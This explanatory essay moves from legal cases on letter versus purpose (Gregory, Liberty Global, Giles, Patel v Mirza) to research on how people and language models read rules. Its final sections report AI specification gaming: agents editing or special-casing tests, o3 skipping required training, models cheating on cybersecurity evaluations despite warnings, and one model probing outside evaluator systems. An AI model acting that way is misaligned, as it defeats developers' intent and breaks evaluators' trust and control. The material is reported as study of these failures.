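The Revenue Act of 1928 defined a reorganization to include any transfer of a company's assets to another company that the same shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. The transfer to Averill fitted this definition exactly. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who runs the federal tax service, called Averill a fiction and demanded another $10,678.16 in tax.

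Gregory won before the Board of Tax Appeals, a specialist tribunal. Steenhagen (1932), in *Gregory v. Commissioner*, wrote that "a statute so meticulously drafted" had to be read literally. He added that the same rules would favour the government in some cases and the taxpayer in others. That is fair, because a taxpayer can seldom escape harsh wording by showing that Congress had not foreseen her case.

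On appeal, Judge Learned Hand ruled for the Commissioner in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He agreed with the Board that Gregory's motive was irrelevant, because people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low and there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes." But he reasoned that a transaction can match the dictionary definition of each word in a statute and still fall outside it, since the meaning of a sentence can be more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganizations so that taxes would not stop businesses from merging or dividing, as its committee reports said, but Averill had never conducted any business.

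The Supreme Court affirmed his decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice George Sutherland asked whether what Gregory did, apart from her tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". He also found some support in the text, which exempted only shares distributed under a plan of reorganization. He took that to mean a plan to reorganize a business. Gregory's plan was to move some shares to herself, and Sutherland wrote that a ruling in her favour would "exalt artifice above reality".

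Neither Hand nor Sutherland mentioned the no-profit maxim, and it would not have helped them. Gregory had done nothing unlawful. A judge could call her tax saving the profit of a wrong only after showing that she wasn't entitled to it, and by then he would not need the maxim. Both judges made an interpretive argument similar to Earl's, but with better evidence of what the lawmakers wanted. Hand had committee reports and related provisions.

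Their weak point is that Congress had defined "reorganization", and legislators usually define a word to replace its ordinary meaning. Sutherland in effect put some of that meaning back. His reading is still persuasive, because Gregory's literal reading would have largely defeated another provision of the same statute. Anyone who controlled a company could have avoided the tax on this kind of dividend by creating and dissolving another company within a week.

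Hand also wrote that Averill had been a real company and that its transfers had passed title to the shares. Gregory lost only the tax treatment she wanted. A constructive trust works in much the same way, letting title pass to a murdering heir but denying the heir the benefit of the property.

### The economic substance test

Later courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, which lets them deny the tax benefits of a transaction that follows the wording of the tax code but achieves little apart from saving tax. Congress enacted the doctrine in 2010 as section 7701(o) of title 26 of the United States Code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from that tax (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed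 IRS Attention*, 2026).

Suppose a company pays an adviser $50,000 to arrange a circular series of trades. The trades create a $1 million loss on paper, but afterwards the company owns exactly what it owned before. With a tax rate of 21%, the loss saves it $210,000. Without the tax saving, the company would have spent $50,000 on nothing, so the trades fail both requirements. Congress also added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, which rises to 40% if the company did not adequately disclose the transaction. Good faith is generally no defence. Ignoring interest, the possible results are these:

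| | Tax saved | Fee | Penalty | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme succeeds | $210,000 | $50,000 | None | $160,000 better off |
| Court denies the loss, company had disclosed | None | $50,000 | $42,000 | $92,000 worse off |
| Court denies the loss, company had not disclosed | None | $50,000 | $84,000 | $134,000 worse off |

Now suppose another company bought shares for $3 million and sells them for $2 million in December, only to set the loss against other gains that year. It also saves $210,000 in tax. Taken alone, the purpose requirement would deny it the deduction. Few people would want that result, because the company really did lose $1 million and taxpayers are free to choose when to sell. The company keeps the deduction only if the doctrine is not "relevant" to such a sale. Congress did not define that word, but told courts to decide what is relevant as if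 it had never passed the section.

The dispute over Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, depended on the meaning of this word. The company used a plan it called "Project Soy" to take advantage of a gap between the effective dates of two parts of the 2017 tax law, according to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*. It sought a refund of $110 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026). PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026) explains that the company had conceded that the plan's first three steps had no substantial non-tax purpose and did not meaningfully change its economic position. The company argued that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant.

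The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Liberty Global by two to one in April 2026, in an opinion by Judge Murphy (2026). The court held that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer mechanically uses the tax code to get "a benefit not intended by Congress", as quoted in Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*. In August the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Eid (2026), in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, dissented with two colleagues, objecting that the test relies too much on courts and the government to tell taxpayers where they stand.

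Her objection has force. Whether Congress intended the benefit is often the whole dispute, so a test that depends on the answer gives a planner little guidance. Judges can also learn less about intention from an effective date than from a word like "reorganization". But it is hard to believe that Congress wanted some companies to gain from a mismatch between two dates.

Reliance matters more here than it did in *Riggs*. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that taxpayers may generally rely on the code's detailed rules when planning transactions, although courts can deny a benefit despite literal compliance. A company that reads the code correctly and still pays a penalty has a much stronger complaint about the lack of fair warning than Elmer had.

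Section 7701(o) and the residual clause in the Uniform Probate Code both give courts a general principle for cases that detailed rules handle badly. But the residual clause applies only to someone who has killed, and people usually know whether they have killed someone. The tax provision doesn't require any comparable act, so its limits are much harder to predict.

### Giles and the silenced witness

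Dwayne Giles shot his former girlfriend, Brenda Avie, six times in September 2002. At his murder trial he claimed self-defence and described her as jealous and violent. In response, the prosecution introduced statements Avie had made to a police officer about three weeks before her death, in which she said Giles had choked her, punched her and threatened her with a knife. The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him, normally by cross-examination, but the California courts held that Giles had lost this right by killing her.

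Courts had long admitted the earlier statements of witnesses whom a defendant had bribed or driven away. A 1756 treatise on evidence and the U.S. Supreme Court in 1879 both justified this practice by the no-profit maxim, and it looks like a natural use of the maxim. In *Giles v. California* (2008), however, six of the nine justices voted to send the case back. Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court held that a defendant forfeits the right to confront a witness only if he meant to stop the witness from testifying.

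Scalia accepted that earlier authorities had invoked the maxim, but thought they were referring to witness tampering. He treated the maxim as the reason for a narrower rule, and looked to old cases for the rule's limits. In 1791, for example, George Dingler was tried for killing his wife Jane. Before she died, she had described the stabbing to a magistrate under oath. The court excluded her statement, and the prosecutor did not argue that Dingler had forfeited his right to object. Scalia found no decision before 1985 that applied forfeiture without evidence that the defendant had meant to keep the witness from testifying.

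Justice Breyer, dissenting, explained the old cases differently. He thought the forfeiture rule then covered only statements that a defendant had already had a chance to challenge, so it could not have helped Dingler's prosecutor. Justice Souter, who voted with Scalia, thought the early cases were not precise enough to settle the question. The history therefore supports the decision less strongly than Scalia suggested.

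Breyer also relied on the slayer rules. A killer loses an inheritance or insurance money whether or not he killed for it, and Breyer saw no reason to treat evidence differently. A man who kills his wife in a rage keeps her statements out of court just as effectively as one who planned to silence her. Under the majority's rule, a man who kills his wife in a rage keeps his right to object to her statements, even though he could lose it by threatening her to stop her testifying.

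Scalia replied that states may allocate property as they see fit but may not take away a defendant's right to a fair trial because a judge already thinks he is guilty. Souter explained that if the killing alone were enough to admit Avie's statements, the judge would admit them because Giles had probably killed her unlawfully, and the jury would then use them to decide whether he had. Slayer rules do not have this problem because a probate court can establish who killed the owner before it decides what the killer loses.

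Requiring a purpose does not remove all of the circularity, because a judge must still make a finding about the killing before the jury does. But the judge also considers a different wrong, the attempt to keep evidence from a court, which can justify the loss of a trial right in a way that the disputed murder cannot. The killer's loss differs too, because an heir who kills loses property he had not yet acquired, while Giles would have lost a protection that every defendant, including an innocent one, has from the start.

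Forfeiture can apply even if silencing the witness was not the killer's only aim. In *People v. Banos, No. B194272* (FindLaw, 2009), a California court applied it to a man who may also have had other motives. Carelessness is not enough for forfeiture. *Down but Not Out* gives the example of a defendant who negligently hits another car the evening before his trial, not knowing that the driver is a witness. He keeps his right to object even though his driving kept her out of court.

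### Money for an illegal bet

In the UK Supreme Court case *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016), Mr Patel had given Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information, which would have been a crime. The information never arrived and Mirza placed no bets, but he kept the money. When Patel sued to get it back, Mirza argued that a court should not help someone who had joined an illegal scheme.

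In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), Lord Toulson traced the illegality defence to Lord Mansfield, who said in 1775 that "no court will lend its aid" to a claim based on an illegal or immoral act. The no-profit maxim is one of the reasons for the defence, but here it mostly favours Patel. He had hoped to make a profit from a crime, but getting his own money back would not give him one. Mirza had joined the same scheme and would be £620,000 richer if Patel lost.

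English courts had been using the reliance rule from *Tinsley v Milligan*, under which a claim failed if the claimant had to rely on the illegality to make it. Lord Hodge, one of the judges in *Patel*, recounted the facts of *Tinsley* in a speech. Miss Milligan had a share in a house that stood in Miss Tinsley's name, an arrangement that helped Miss Milligan make dishonest benefit claims. When they fell out, Miss Milligan won her share by showing that she had helped pay for the house. But if a father had put a house in his son's name for the same dishonest reason, the law would have presumed a gift, and he would have had to reveal the fraud to rebut that. The result could therefore depend on a family relationship that had nothing to do with the seriousness of the fraud.

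All nine judges ruled for Patel, and a majority abandoned the reliance rule. A court must now consider:

- the purpose of the law that the claimant broke, and whether refusing the claim would serve it;
- any other public policy that refusing the claim would harm;
- whether refusal would be a proportionate response, given such matters as how serious and deliberate the conduct was.

Three judges thought this mixture of factors made the law less certain. They would have let Patel recover his money simply because repayment returned both men to where they would have been without the illegal bargain. Lord Kerr, in the majority, answered that the old rules had not been predictable anyway, and that people who make illegal agreements have a weak claim to predictability. The minority's simpler reasoning was enough to decide Patel's case, but it is less useful when a claimant wants compensation for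 a loss, as two later claimants did.

Lord Burrows (2022), in *The Illegality Defence after Patel v Mirza*, compares the cases of Ms Grondona and Ms Henderson. Ms Grondona had taken part in a mortgage fraud, and her solicitors then negligently failed to register her lease of a flat. The Supreme Court let her recover damages of £78,000 plus interest, partly because she was seeking compensation for a loss and not profit from the fraud. Ms Henderson had killed her mother during a psychotic episode, after a health authority negligently failed to return her to hospital. Her claim included the inheritance she had lost under the forfeiture rule, so if she had won, the health authority would have paid her what that rule denied her. The court refused the claim because the criminal law held her responsible for the killing, and a civil court would contradict that by compensating her for its consequences.

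### When the maxim applies

A court can apply the no-profit maxim only if it can identify a wrong without first deciding who deserves the benefit. Killing someone, bribing a witness and insider dealing are wrong whether or not anybody gains. In *Gregory*, by contrast, the only thing to object to was the tax saving itself.

The wrong must also have produced the benefit. Grondona's fraud was part of the background to her claim, but her loss came from her solicitors' mistake. Henderson, by contrast, lost her inheritance because she had killed her mother.

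Whether the wrongdoer must also have meant to gain depends on what the court would take away. Slayer rules do not require intent to gain, but the court required it in *Giles* because the defendant stood to lose a safeguard against mistaken conviction.

Wrongdoers sometimes keep the profit even from a crime committed for gain, as Dworkin's example of adverse possession suggests. In the *St John Shipping* case of 1957, which Toulson describes, a ship's master overloaded his vessel and a criminal court fined him £1,200. The overloading earned the shipowners an extra £2,295 for carrying cargo. Mr Justice Devlin made the cargo owners pay it, so the shipowners gained £1,095 even if they covered the fine. He reasoned that if the statute had made the contract unlawful, the shipowners would have lost all payment for carrying the cargo, a far heavier penalty than Parliament had set, and for conduct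 that might have been unintentional. Judge Gray had raised a similar objection to *Riggs*, which is stronger here because the shipowners had delivered the cargo safely and had a contract for the price.

When nobody has committed a separate wrong, courts have other ways to deal with a windfall that comes from reading a rule literally. They can interpret the rule by its purpose, as Hand and Sutherland did, apply a general provision such as section 7701(o), or enforce the wording and leave the legislature to change it. Interpreting a rule by its purpose is easiest to defend when there is good evidence of that purpose and the literal result would defeat it. When the evidence is thin and people have made reasonable plans based on the text, it is usually better for courts to let them keep the benefit and for the legislature to amend the rule for the future.

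## How people and language models read rules when letter and purpose part, 2014–2026

Judges Earl and Gray read the statute of wills differently, and neither had evidence about how other people read such rules. In experiments published since 2014, psychologists have asked thousands of people to decide cases in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. Computer scientists have given language models similar cases. In most of these experiments the subject, like a judge, has nothing to gain from deciding either way.

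### Blame, tickets and breaking the rule

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, ran five small online studies of when people think someone deserves blame or a penalty. They defined the spirit of a law as the intention people perceive behind it, which may not be what the lawmakers wanted. In three of the studies, with 81, 61 and 60 participants, people imagined being a driver in one of two versions of a situation.

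| Situation | Called it illegal | Thought it violated the law's intention | Thought they should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Driving at 87 mph where the limit is 55 | 90.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Parking over the line, towards a wall | 87.1% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Parking over the line, into another space | 93.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Disabled driver in a disabled space, car without the required plate | 83.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
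| Driver who is not disabled in a disabled space, car with the plate | 23.3% | 80.0% | 33.3% |

The speeding result could simply mean that people forgive small offences. The parking study is better evidence, because the car is parked over the line in both versions and only the obstruction differs.

The disabled parking space comes closest to a literal windfall. The rule, at an invented university, let any car with a disabled plate use the space, so a non-disabled driver could park such a car there without breaking it. A third of participants would accept a ticket as that driver, and more than half would accept one as a disabled driver whose borrowed car lacked the plate. Garcia and colleagues stress the first figure and argue that purpose mattered most. The gap between the figures could be chance, but if they were right, clearly more participants should have accepted the ticket as the non-disabled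 driver.

A ticket is also a penalty, and people may hesitate to punish someone who followed the wording of a rule, even if they object to what that person gained. The study had no question about whether the driver should have to move the car, which would be closer to what the court did to Elmer Palmer.

The other two studies looked for correlations. In one, 122 people judged a speeding driver, a taxpayer who had not reported a $500 speaking fee and an angler who had caught eight trout where the limit was six. The more they thought an act violated the law's intention, the more they favoured a ticket (correlations of 0.37 to 0.67). In the other, 40 people watched a news report about a homeowner in Georgia who had shot dead a wandering man with Alzheimer's disease. The state's "stand-your-ground" law may have protected the homeowner. The more participants thought he had violated the law's intention,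 the more they blamed him (a correlation of 0.60).

These correlations are hard to interpret because people who already blame the homeowner may conclude that the legislators cannot have wanted to protect him. Earl may have reasoned the same way when he imagined a conversation with the lawmakers.

### Why lawyers keep to the text

Legal philosophers' standard example of this conflict is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. H. L. A. Hart thought that the words of such a rule settle at least some cases. The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller replied by asking whether the ban would stop people from setting up a working military truck as a war memorial. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, took up the dispute by asking whether ordinary people who have to obey a rule identify it with its text or with its purpose.

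In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) asked people at 15 field sites in different cultures which acts violate a rule, and found a widespread tendency to rely on the letter. But according to the summary of the results in *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), participants blamed people who defeated a rule's purpose while obeying its words, and did not blame those who broke only the words.

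This helps explain why lawyers disagree about *Riggs* even though almost everyone approves of the result. A person who followed this pattern would condemn Elmer Palmer but still say the statute gave him the farm. That is close to Ames's view that the killer acquires title but cannot keep it. The studies give Ames only indirect support, because deciding that someone deserves blame does not settle who should have the property.

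The preference for the letter was stronger in some places than in others. Hannikainen and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much people's moral view of an act affected their judgment of whether it broke the rule. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to set their moral view aside altogether. The courts that rejected *Riggs* did much the same, often calling the murderer's claim repugnant and then allowing it. Comparing lawyers with other people cannot show whether legal training produces this habit or law attracts people who already have it.

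Hannikainen and colleagues, whose studies had 5,794 participants in all, also tested whether people keep to a rule's text because it helps them coordinate. In a two-player game, an incentive to reach the same decision about a rule without communicating made participants follow its literal meaning more closely. The researchers conclude that the wording gives people something to agree on when they disagree morally about a rule's purpose.

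Judge Shauck had defended literal reading in Ohio on similar grounds, arguing that it provided certainty. The game supports his argument where people disagree about a rule's purpose. It supports it less in a case like Elmer's, because two people asked separately whether lawmakers wanted poisoners to inherit would probably give the same answer. They might well disagree about a son who kills his father in a drunken quarrel, and a literal reading is more useful there.

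### Using a loophole requires understanding the speaker

A person can also satisfy the words of a request by misunderstanding it on purpose. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered a Cossack cavalry unit to block a crowd of marching mill-workers. The riders formed their horses into a barrier and kept still while the marchers ducked under the horses.

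A confused rider who thought he had only been told to stand there would have done exactly the same, but he would not have been using a loophole. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, list what a loophole requires. The person must:

1. have a goal of their own;
2. work out what the speaker wants;
3. see that the two conflict;
4. notice that the speaker's words allow another reading.

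The second requirement matters most here. Explaining an instruction's purpose more clearly will help someone who has honestly misunderstood it, but someone using a loophole already knows the purpose.

Bridgers and colleagues found in three studies that loopholes are common and that people use them most often with equals or superiors. People reliably told loopholes apart from obedience and refusal. They expected others to use a loophole when the parties' goals conflicted and open refusal would have bad consequences.

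Children start using loopholes at around five or six, according to *Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants. Children expected a loophole to bring less trouble than disobedience, and they became better at inventing loopholes between the ages of five and ten. As part of the same project, Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about their children's loopholes, according to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*.

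In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) studied how children invent and judge loopholes. In one story, a father tells a boy playing with Lego that it's time to get in the tub, and the boy climbs into the empty bath and goes on playing. When 60 children aged five to nine were asked to think of tricks like this for characters in other stories, 159 of their 357 answers were loopholes. Another 78 children rated, on a four-point scale, how much trouble each response would cause. They rated loopholes about 0.4 points below refusal but 1.8 points above obedience, so they expected parents to recognize the trick and be only slightly more lenient than they would be with refusal.

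Parece and colleagues tested whether using a loophole still brings less trouble than refusing when the act is morally wrong. In their first experiment, half of the 360 adults read everyday stories, such as one about a man who is told not to bounce balls in the kitchen and starts bouncing his basketball in the living room. The other half read about moral wrongs. In one story, a man takes a package from a neighbour's porch, and when a friend tells him to put it back, he returns it and takes a different one. Participants rated how much trouble they expected from 0 to 10. In the everyday stories, ratings were about 1.1 points lower for loopholes than for refusal. In the moral stories, they were only 0.25 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

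In a second experiment, the researchers asked 150 adults directly whether the loophole or the refusal would cause more trouble. Based on the published regression, participants picked the loophole as more trouble about 15% of the time in the everyday stories and 32% in the moral ones. A moral wrong therefore removed much of the loophole's advantage over refusal. The researchers had thought it might make the loophole worse than refusal, but it did not.

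The researchers do not claim to know why this happens, but they suggest that the harm may matter. This seems likely in the story about the packages, because the neighbour loses a package whichever one the thief keeps. Elmer Palmer also did a serious wrong, but unlike the children he did not exploit an ambiguity, since the statute's words plainly entitled him to inherit. The studies therefore bear on his case mainly by suggesting that keeping to a rule's wording does little to excuse an act that is itself wrong.

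### The first tests of language models

Rules for machines once had to be written in code, which leaves no room for common sense when it is applied. Programmers still have to interpret a rule to write it in code. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations for the same driving data.

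Nay proposed giving language models legal standards instead, because a standard such as fiduciary duty, the duty to act in another person's interests, can convey the purpose of an instruction without listing every case. He tested models on thousands of questions about this duty, drawn from American court opinions. In January 2023, OpenAI's latest model answered 78% correctly. The company's previous release answered 73% correctly, and a model from 2020 answered 27%, which was worse than guessing.

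Murthy and colleagues gave models the same stories about disobedient children. Most of the larger models rated obedience, loopholes and refusal much as children did. But none could invent loopholes as well as eight- and nine-year-olds, and their attempts often consisted of hiding or pretending. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Fifty-six rules and five models

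Developers also use language models to judge whether other models' answers follow written principles, and then train new models on those judgments. How the judging model interprets a principle can therefore affect how a new model behaves. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton tested how consistent such judgments are, using 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. One rule requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

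Five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, read real conversations between people and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule about humanity's benefit and another about equality, they disagreed in more than 85%.

This measure is strict, because a single dissent among the five models counts as a lack of consensus. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87% of the time, all five would agree in only about half the cases (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). The finding shows that a developer could often get a different verdict by changing the judge, but it doesn't show that the models' verdicts were close to random.

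To measure the size of the disagreement, the team used Shannon entropy, D = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the judges that gave each verdict. With five judges, two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, the values are:

| Split among the five judges | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 |

He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and used 5,000 conversations to test 12 instructions for reading them. One instruction asked for a narrow reading, another asked for a broad one, and the other ten came from the canons of construction, the traditional guidelines lawyers use to interpret statutes. For every rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Several instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's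 benefit.

The team also had a model rewrite unclear rules to reduce disagreement, much as a legislature might amend a statute after judges divide over it. This also made the verdicts more consistent. Consistency is a limited goal, though, because judges who agree can all be wrong, and the experiment had no correct answers to check their verdicts against.

To see how the models read rules without guidance, the researchers also took cases where the narrow and broad instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict it gave with neither instruction. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall. Exceptions included a rule against toxic, racist and sexist responses, which most of the models read narrowly.

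He and colleagues match narrow reading with textualism and broad reading with purposive reading, but in *Riggs* the purposive reading was the narrower one. Earl used purpose to make the statute cover fewer people than its words did, and Gray's literal reading covered more. A model that reads rules broadly might therefore apply the statute of wills to Elmer. The rules also differ, since the statute of wills was fairly precise and a rule about humanity's benefit has little precise wording to follow. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't show that language models read rules as Earl did while people, who tend to judge violations by the letter, read them as Gray did.

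A broad reading can also go badly wrong. In an example from the same paper, the researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple who had not heard about a deadly virus and a strict lockdown asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift for their safety and released them only after reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. It followed the law's obvious purpose of protecting people, but in a way that few people would want.

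The five judges in the main experiment are small, old models by the standards of late 2026, so current models may agree more often. But some of the disagreement probably comes from the rules themselves, and careful human judges would also argue about what a desire solely for humanity's benefit requires.

### Recognising the unintended reading and acting on it

Choi and colleagues asked models directly what a speaker wanted. In one scenario, a user asks for "some" of the objects a model holds, such as gold rings, and the model must say whether the user wants one or more than one. Eleven of the fourteen models chose "more than one" every time. The other three, all among the smaller models, made mistakes.

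The models did much worse on a question about tax. An ambiguous rule joined three conditions with "and" and "or", so a client's tax depended on how the reader grouped them. The researchers asked whether the government would prefer the client to pay more or less, and counted "more" as the right answer. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, chose it only 39% of the time, and the largest Qwen model less than 4%. Some models reasoned that high taxes can reduce revenue by discouraging work or encouraging avoidance.

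The researchers scored these answers as errors, which is debatable because governments often want particular people to pay less tax, as with the exemption Evelyn Gregory used. Recognising an unintended reading requires knowing what the author intended, which is easy when someone asks for some rings but much harder with a tax statute.

All these questions test whether a model recognizes what the speaker means when it has no conflicting goal of its own, so a high score cannot show how an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, will act when the unintended reading gives it a better result. Finding a loophole partly depends on understanding the speaker, so a model that is better at interpretation may also be better at finding loopholes.

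Choi and colleagues tested this by telling the models to comply with the user but also to keep as many objects as possible. Llama 3.1 70B had answered every question about the user's meaning correctly, yet it handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. One of its explanations was that "some" usually means a small number and that one was the smallest number that would satisfy the request. The largest Qwen model had done equally well on the questions about meaning but generally handed over more than one object.

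## AI agents that satisfy the letter of a task, 2016–2026

Choi and colleagues deliberately gave their models a reason to exploit an ambiguity. Developers often give AI agents a similar reason by accident, by training or judging them on a score that only partly captures what the developers want. Specification gaming is when an AI system meets its stated objective or instruction in a way that defeats what the author of that objective or instruction wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when the system exploits the score or test that developers use to train or judge it.

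A high score obtained in this way is a windfall from reading the task literally. Elmer Palmer presumably knew that the statute of wills was not meant to reward a poisoner, but an agent may not know that its task was not meant to reward what it did. Studies vary considerably in how well they can distinguish agents that misunderstood what the user wanted from agents that understood but did something else.

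### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

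The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. This can produce circling as follows:

1. The designers want a finished race but give the algorithm the points, which are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the goal.
2. The untrained agent steers more or less at random and sometimes hits a target.
3. The algorithm makes the steering that led to those points more likely.
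4. The boat eventually wanders into the lagoon, where it collects points faster than on the course.
5. The algorithm treats these points like any others, so it strengthens the circling.
6. After enough repetitions, the agent does little else.

If a completed race earns 1,000 points and circling for the same time earns 1,200, then the more often an agent circles, the higher its average score and the fewer races it finishes. Training therefore pushes it towards circling in every game. More training will not correct this, because circling is the optimal behaviour under this scoring. DeepMind (2020) likewise describes the fault as a reward for targets that changed which behaviour was optimal.

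A better proxy would have helped here, but perfect ones are rare. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy's average value while lowering that of the true goal. If an agent can mix its behaviours at random, as in the example, a useful proxy meets this condition only if it ranks every possible behaviour exactly as the goal does. This is because a mixture's average score is a weighted average of its parts' scores, so if the proxy and the goal rank behaviours differently, some change in the mixture raises the proxy's average while lowering the goal's. The result does not show that training will find such a change. If an agent can choose from only a limited set of behaviours, an unhackable proxy can be simpler than the goal.

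The boat agent had no written instruction to misread, and its training gave it no idea of a race apart from the points. It was like the confused cavalryman who thinks his orders are just to stand there. The remedy in such a case is to fix the score or add other information about the goal, such as the human demonstrations OpenAI suggested.

### Tests that correct code cannot pass

Agents built on language models are different because they receive tasks in ordinary language and have learned from vast amounts of human writing about what people want. Developers also train many of them by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. Such an agent can therefore have both good information about what the user wants and a learned tendency to pass tests by any available route.

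*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this tendency by making honest success impossible. The researchers took programming tasks from two established collections and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The researchers told the agents to put the description first, so any program that passed the tests had violated the description.

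When each task included one wrong test, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in large software projects but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, which is closer to a loophole. The Claude models tested mostly edited the tests.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions and the ways an agent could end a task. In these comparisons, the tests contradicted each other:

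| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 cheated | o3 cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loosest instructions | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Short problems, strictest instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Large projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Large projects, strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and also to pass all the tests. No program could do both, so an agent that passed may have just followed the wrong half of a contradictory request. The strictest instructions told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to bend the code to pass them. GPT-5 then almost never cheated on the short problems. It may have been unsure before about what took priority, but the result fits equally well if it knew what the user wanted and needed a firmer prohibition.

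The option to stop is more informative. The strict instructions had already described what the user wanted, so the option mainly gave the agent a way to end the task by asking for human help. Cheating fell sharply for both OpenAI models but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that the OpenAI models could often detect that something was wrong with the task, and kept trying to pass partly because the set-up kept prompting them to.

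Misunderstanding probably explains some of the cases. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified code that contradicted its task by citing compatibility with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task.

### Explanations, bans and threats

If agents cheat because they misunderstand the task, explaining it should help more than threatening them. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, tried an explanation in 2025. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents cheated in 80% of runs with METR's original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked them to use only methods "the task's designer likely intended". The increase may be due to chance, but the request evidently did not help.

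In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a software engineer repeated part of METR's work with OpenAI's o3. The task was to make a training script run faster while producing nearly the same trained model. o3 tried to bypass the training in all ten runs, and in one fragment of visible reasoning it wrote that "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". The engineer suspected a misunderstanding and added a sentence saying that the model had to do its own training, then rewrote the whole prompt, but neither change helped. A warning that any cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three runs in ten.

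That warning did not explain what counted as cheating. In the seven honest runs, o3 could presumably infer that skipping the training would count. This is good evidence that its earlier cheating was not due to ignorance, although it comes from one task with ten runs per prompt, judged by another language model. o3 also cheated again when the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared o3 with four other models and likewise found that o3 cheated most, often after being told not to.

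Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran a much larger test, giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and auditing all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the harshest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Some of this drop may reflect better understanding, because a model might think looking up a published solution is fair until someone forbids it. But the comparison cannot show whether the list or the threat reduced cheating, because the prompt combined them.

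Eight models still cheated under that prompt, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. Banning the most obvious shortcut may have led some models to look for another, or it may have stopped only those that tended to search the web.

### What agents wrote about their own cheating

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden sequence of characters by attacking a simulated system, under rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed tried to break these rules at least some of the time. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

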